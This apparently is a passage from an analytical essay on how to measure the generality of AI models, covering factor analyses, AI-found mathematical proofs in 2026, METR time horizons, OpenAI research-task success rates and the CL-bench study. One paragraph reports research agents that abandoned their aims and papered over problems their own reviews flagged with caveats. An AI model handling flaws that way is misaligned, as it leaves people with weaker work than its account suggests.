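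Dhar and colleagues themselves point out that an average hides where a model fails. Two models can have the same average although one fails only the hardest tasks and the other only trivial ones. They therefore turn to a curve ψ(h), the success rate at each level of difficulty h, and measure generality as 1/S, where S is the spread of the model's successes:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here h̄ is the average difficulty at which the model succeeds. This formula differs from the original definition and gives an odd result. S² is 1/12 for a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing beyond, and 64/12 for one that solves everything up to difficulty 4 and nothing beyond. The second model can do everything the first can and more, yet its generality score is only an eighth as high.

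They also claim too much in their statistical argument for testing many tasks. They say that with n tasks and m questions per task, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(nm). But an earlier step in their derivation has a separate term of 1/√n for the choice of tasks, which extra questions cannot reduce. If a model's accuracy varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 30 points, testing ten random tasks leaves a standard error of about 9.5 points, even with a million questions on each. Testing a hundred tasks reduces it to 3 points. So measuring breadth requires many kinds of task more than many questions on each.

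### What a general factor could mean

Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Psychologists found the same pattern in people over a century ago and called the common part of the scores the general factor. Ilić and Gignac (2024), whom Dhar and colleagues cite, found a general factor in the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests. Larger models tended to score higher on this factor, with diminishing returns.

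A shared ability would produce this pattern, but so might size and data alone. A larger model with more training text could learn more law from legal texts and more chemistry from chemistry texts, with nothing in common between the two. The table shows invented scores for eight models, with law first and chemistry second:

| | A shared ability | Size and data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Four small models | 30/30, 30/30, 40/40, 40/40 | 30/30, 30/40, 40/30, 40/40 |
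| Four large models | 70/70, 70/70, 80/80, 80/80 | 70/70, 70/80, 80/70, 80/80 |
| Correlation across all eight | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Correlation among models of one size | 1.00 | 0 |

The two cases look almost the same across all eight models. Comparing models of the same size distinguishes them, but that comparison may be too strict, because a larger network might really have more of a shared ability.

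Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors instead of one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. These factors differed in how they related to model size and instruction training, which would be surprising if size alone explained the correlations between task scores. But this evidence is also correlational, and 29 models is a small sample for factor analysis.

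In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed another explanation, that test scores can correlate because the tests need overlapping sets of skills. Suppose one test needs arithmetic and reading, another needs reading and memory, and a third needs memory and arithmetic. If the three skills are independent and count equally, scores on any two of the tests have a correlation of 0.5, even though no skill is common to all three. Dhar and colleagues use this explanation to argue that evaluators don't need the idea of intelligence. They may be right when the goal is to choose a model, but the explanations predict different results on a new task. A shared ability should help with any task, while a collection of overlapping skills helps only if the task needs one of them.

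Training experiments can test whether an ability carries over from one domain to another more directly than correlations can. In one small example, Tsui trained a model on mostly non-mathematical corrections, and it got better at correcting mathematical errors.

A general factor also doesn't mean that any one model is equally capable at every task. Suppose one model scores 90 on mathematics and 20 on planning, and another scores 80 and 10. The first model is better at both, but each model scores 70 points lower on planning than on mathematics.

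### Proofs that nobody had written

A model that passes a wide range of ordinary tests may have seen the answers in its training text. Open mathematical problems mostly remove that doubt, and AI solved a great many of them in 2026. Early in the year, the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, was a good baseline for what the best models could do. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results that solved or substantially advanced long-standing open problems. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes the company's estimate that finding all ten cost about $2,000 in tokens.

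On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more papers. They contained over 372 full or partial proofs, about 300 of them formally verified, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics.

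The October proofs covered several subfields of mathematics. According to Daily Maverick, Hugo Duminil-Copin, a 2022 Fields medalist, wrote that every major open problem he had ever mentioned in public had been solved overnight. Some of the year's results were disproofs. The Algorithmic Bridge lists two from July, including one of a 153-year-old conjecture. A program can sometimes disprove a conjecture by trying cases until one fails, but proving the Riemann hypothesis required an argument that covers infinitely many cases.

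A model cannot retrieve a proof that nobody has written, but an obscure problem listed as open may already have been solved. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes a website of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, on which 111 entries changed from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025. Some of those problems had been solved years earlier. This is not a realistic worry for the Riemann hypothesis, because mathematicians would have noticed a published proof.

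These results also cannot be text that merely sounds like mathematics. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language in which a program checks every step. TheZvi reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic used Claude to cut the proof from its original 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Fluent nonsense of the kind GPT-4 produced for the rarer cipher would fail the check, though a person or a model still has to find steps that pass.

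The models may have relied on similarities to earlier mathematics, since new proofs usually combine known techniques and developers train models on a great deal of mathematics. One could call this extrapolation from training data, but the term would then also cover much of what mathematicians do when they solve a famous problem, so it would not imply a limit on the models' abilities.

Lists of successes can mislead if nobody counts the failures. In August, a commenter on Understanding AI noted that AI had solved 3 of the 50 open problems in the FrontierMath benchmark, and guessed that OpenAI's ten results were at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures the company had tried. Later results have overtaken those figures, but the objection still applies to any collection that a developer selects. It doesn't apply to counts of how many problems on an existing list have been solved. METR's *How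 much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) used such counts for several lists, including Hilbert's problems, but called the measure crude. Even a low success rate would only show that the models are less reliable, not that they had looked up the answers.

### Why success may not carry over to other fields

Mathematics suits training unusually well because a program can check answers and reward correct ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report by MIT Technology Review, attributes the gains in both mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. A model may therefore be general within mathematics and still lack abilities that other work needs.

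Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* suggests that AI's success depends on how deductive a field is. Theoretical computer science, which also relies on proof, has had a series of major AI results. AI's record in physics is mixed. An OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity, but this is weak evidence of a limit because physicists have also failed to produce one after decades of trying.

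A better test uses questions that people have already answered. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (August 2026) describes a test that gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of model use and computing. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers.

The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers, but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. Their own automated reviews identified many of the problems that the experts later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats instead of fixing the problems, so their self-correction was incomplete.

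Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a similar weakness in November. It asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Uneven success at research work

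Success varies widely even within one kind of job. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often coding agents complete research tasks for its staff without help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23 to 46 percent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. The table adds two rates from a Russian news report, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

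| Type of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code that serves models to users | 25% |

Work on the code that serves models has the lowest success rate even though engineers can run and test that code, so whether a program can check the work does not fully explain this pattern. The tasks may differ in difficulty, but that is hard to tell without success rates for people on the same tasks. Success rates vary less across broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives 69 percent for communication, 58 for analysis and 43 for building research infrastructure.

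The improvement since March is also hard to interpret because, as iXBT notes, staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. The figures understate the progress if staff now delegate harder tasks, and overstate it if they have learned which tasks to avoid.

### What a time horizon measures

METR tries to put different tasks on one scale by measuring how long they take people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. METR estimates it by fitting a curve that can be written as:

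p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks and 20 percent of 32-hour tasks.

The best models' horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

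A horizon summarizes performance but shows little about how even it is across tasks. Two models can have the same horizon even if one has a 50 percent chance on every eight-hour task and the other always solves half of them and never solves the rest. The curve can also be misleading at its ends. A note by METR (2026) explains that, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, a model that improves on very long tasks may get a lower estimate for how long a task it can do 80 percent of the time.

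Estimates of long horizons have also been uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives a spring estimate of 12 hours, with a range from 5 to 66. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the earlier task set had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, and that many of them were cybersecurity and machine learning tasks, which developers were already training their models to do. The new tasks were partly a response to such problems.

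The choice of tasks matters more for generality. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges between the original tasks and real work. A program scores the tasks, which involve no other agents, and few of them punish mistakes or limit resources. METR also says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that scores drop substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests.

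Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such benchmarks with companies' own records and argues that models do far worse on real work. OpenAI's figures fit this. A success rate of 46 percent on tasks of two to four hours implies a horizon of perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, and because employees often know things about a job that the agent hasn't been told. Still, a gap this large is good evidence that a horizon measured on one set of tasks doesn't carry over to another.

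### Learning from unfamiliar material

Real work often depends on a manual, a contract or a set of measurements that a model has never seen. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built CL-bench to test whether models can learn from such material. Experts wrote or collected 500 texts, including the laws of a fictional country and the rules of an invented programming language, and set 1,899 tasks on them. To check that the tasks required the texts, the researchers gave a model the tasks without them, and it solved fewer than 1 percent.

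With the text, ten reasoning models solved an average of 17.2 percent, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent. These results date from February 2026, so they do not show what the leading models can do in December.

The scores make the models look worse than they are because a task counts as solved only if the answer meets every requirement on a list, and the lists average about 17 items. A model that met each requirement 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only 24 percent of the tasks. In one task, an operator asked for an urgent drone delivery using a command that did not exist. Gemini 3 Pro correctly refused to use the command, but its answer failed because the alternative it gave left out a required safety request and the drone's number.

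The kinds of failure are more informative than the overall score. Models solved an average of 11.8 percent of tasks that required them to discover a pattern in data or work within a simulation, and did better when the text stated the rules. GPT-5.1 solved over 40 percent of tasks on legal and technical regulations, while most models solved under 15 percent of tasks on new mathematical systems. More than half of GPT-5.1's failures involved ignoring something in the text, and more reasoning raised its score only from 21.2 to 23.7 percent.

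### How much unevenness generality allows

People's abilities are uneven too. A brilliant mathematician may be a poor manager and unable to write code that serves models, but nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. So a model's weak spots do not rule out generality by themselves, and no common definition sets a limit on how large those weak spots can be.

Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. By this standard, the mathematician's inability to write the code today doesn't count against their generality if they could learn to write it. Bakshi also warns that human intelligence is the only example available, so it is hard to tell which of its features any general intelligence would need. The human pattern of strengths and weaknesses may not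 be one of them.

The definition doesn't specify whether the model or its developers must do the work of acquiring new skills. A person who learns a new job keeps the skill, but a model in use doesn't unless it keeps notes or a developer trains it again. OpenAI's success rates on some tasks doubled in seven months, but the company also released new models in that time, so much of the gain may reflect the developers' work. If developers had to train a model separately for every new kind of job, its breadth would be real and useful but would come largely from the developers.

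A direct comparison would give capable people a kind of work that a model does badly and that is also new to them. Both would get the same documents and feedback and enough time to practise, and the model could keep notes. If the people improved steadily while the model kept repeating its early mistakes, its weakness would be a lack of generality. If both improved at a similar rate, the model would have been missing only information or practice.
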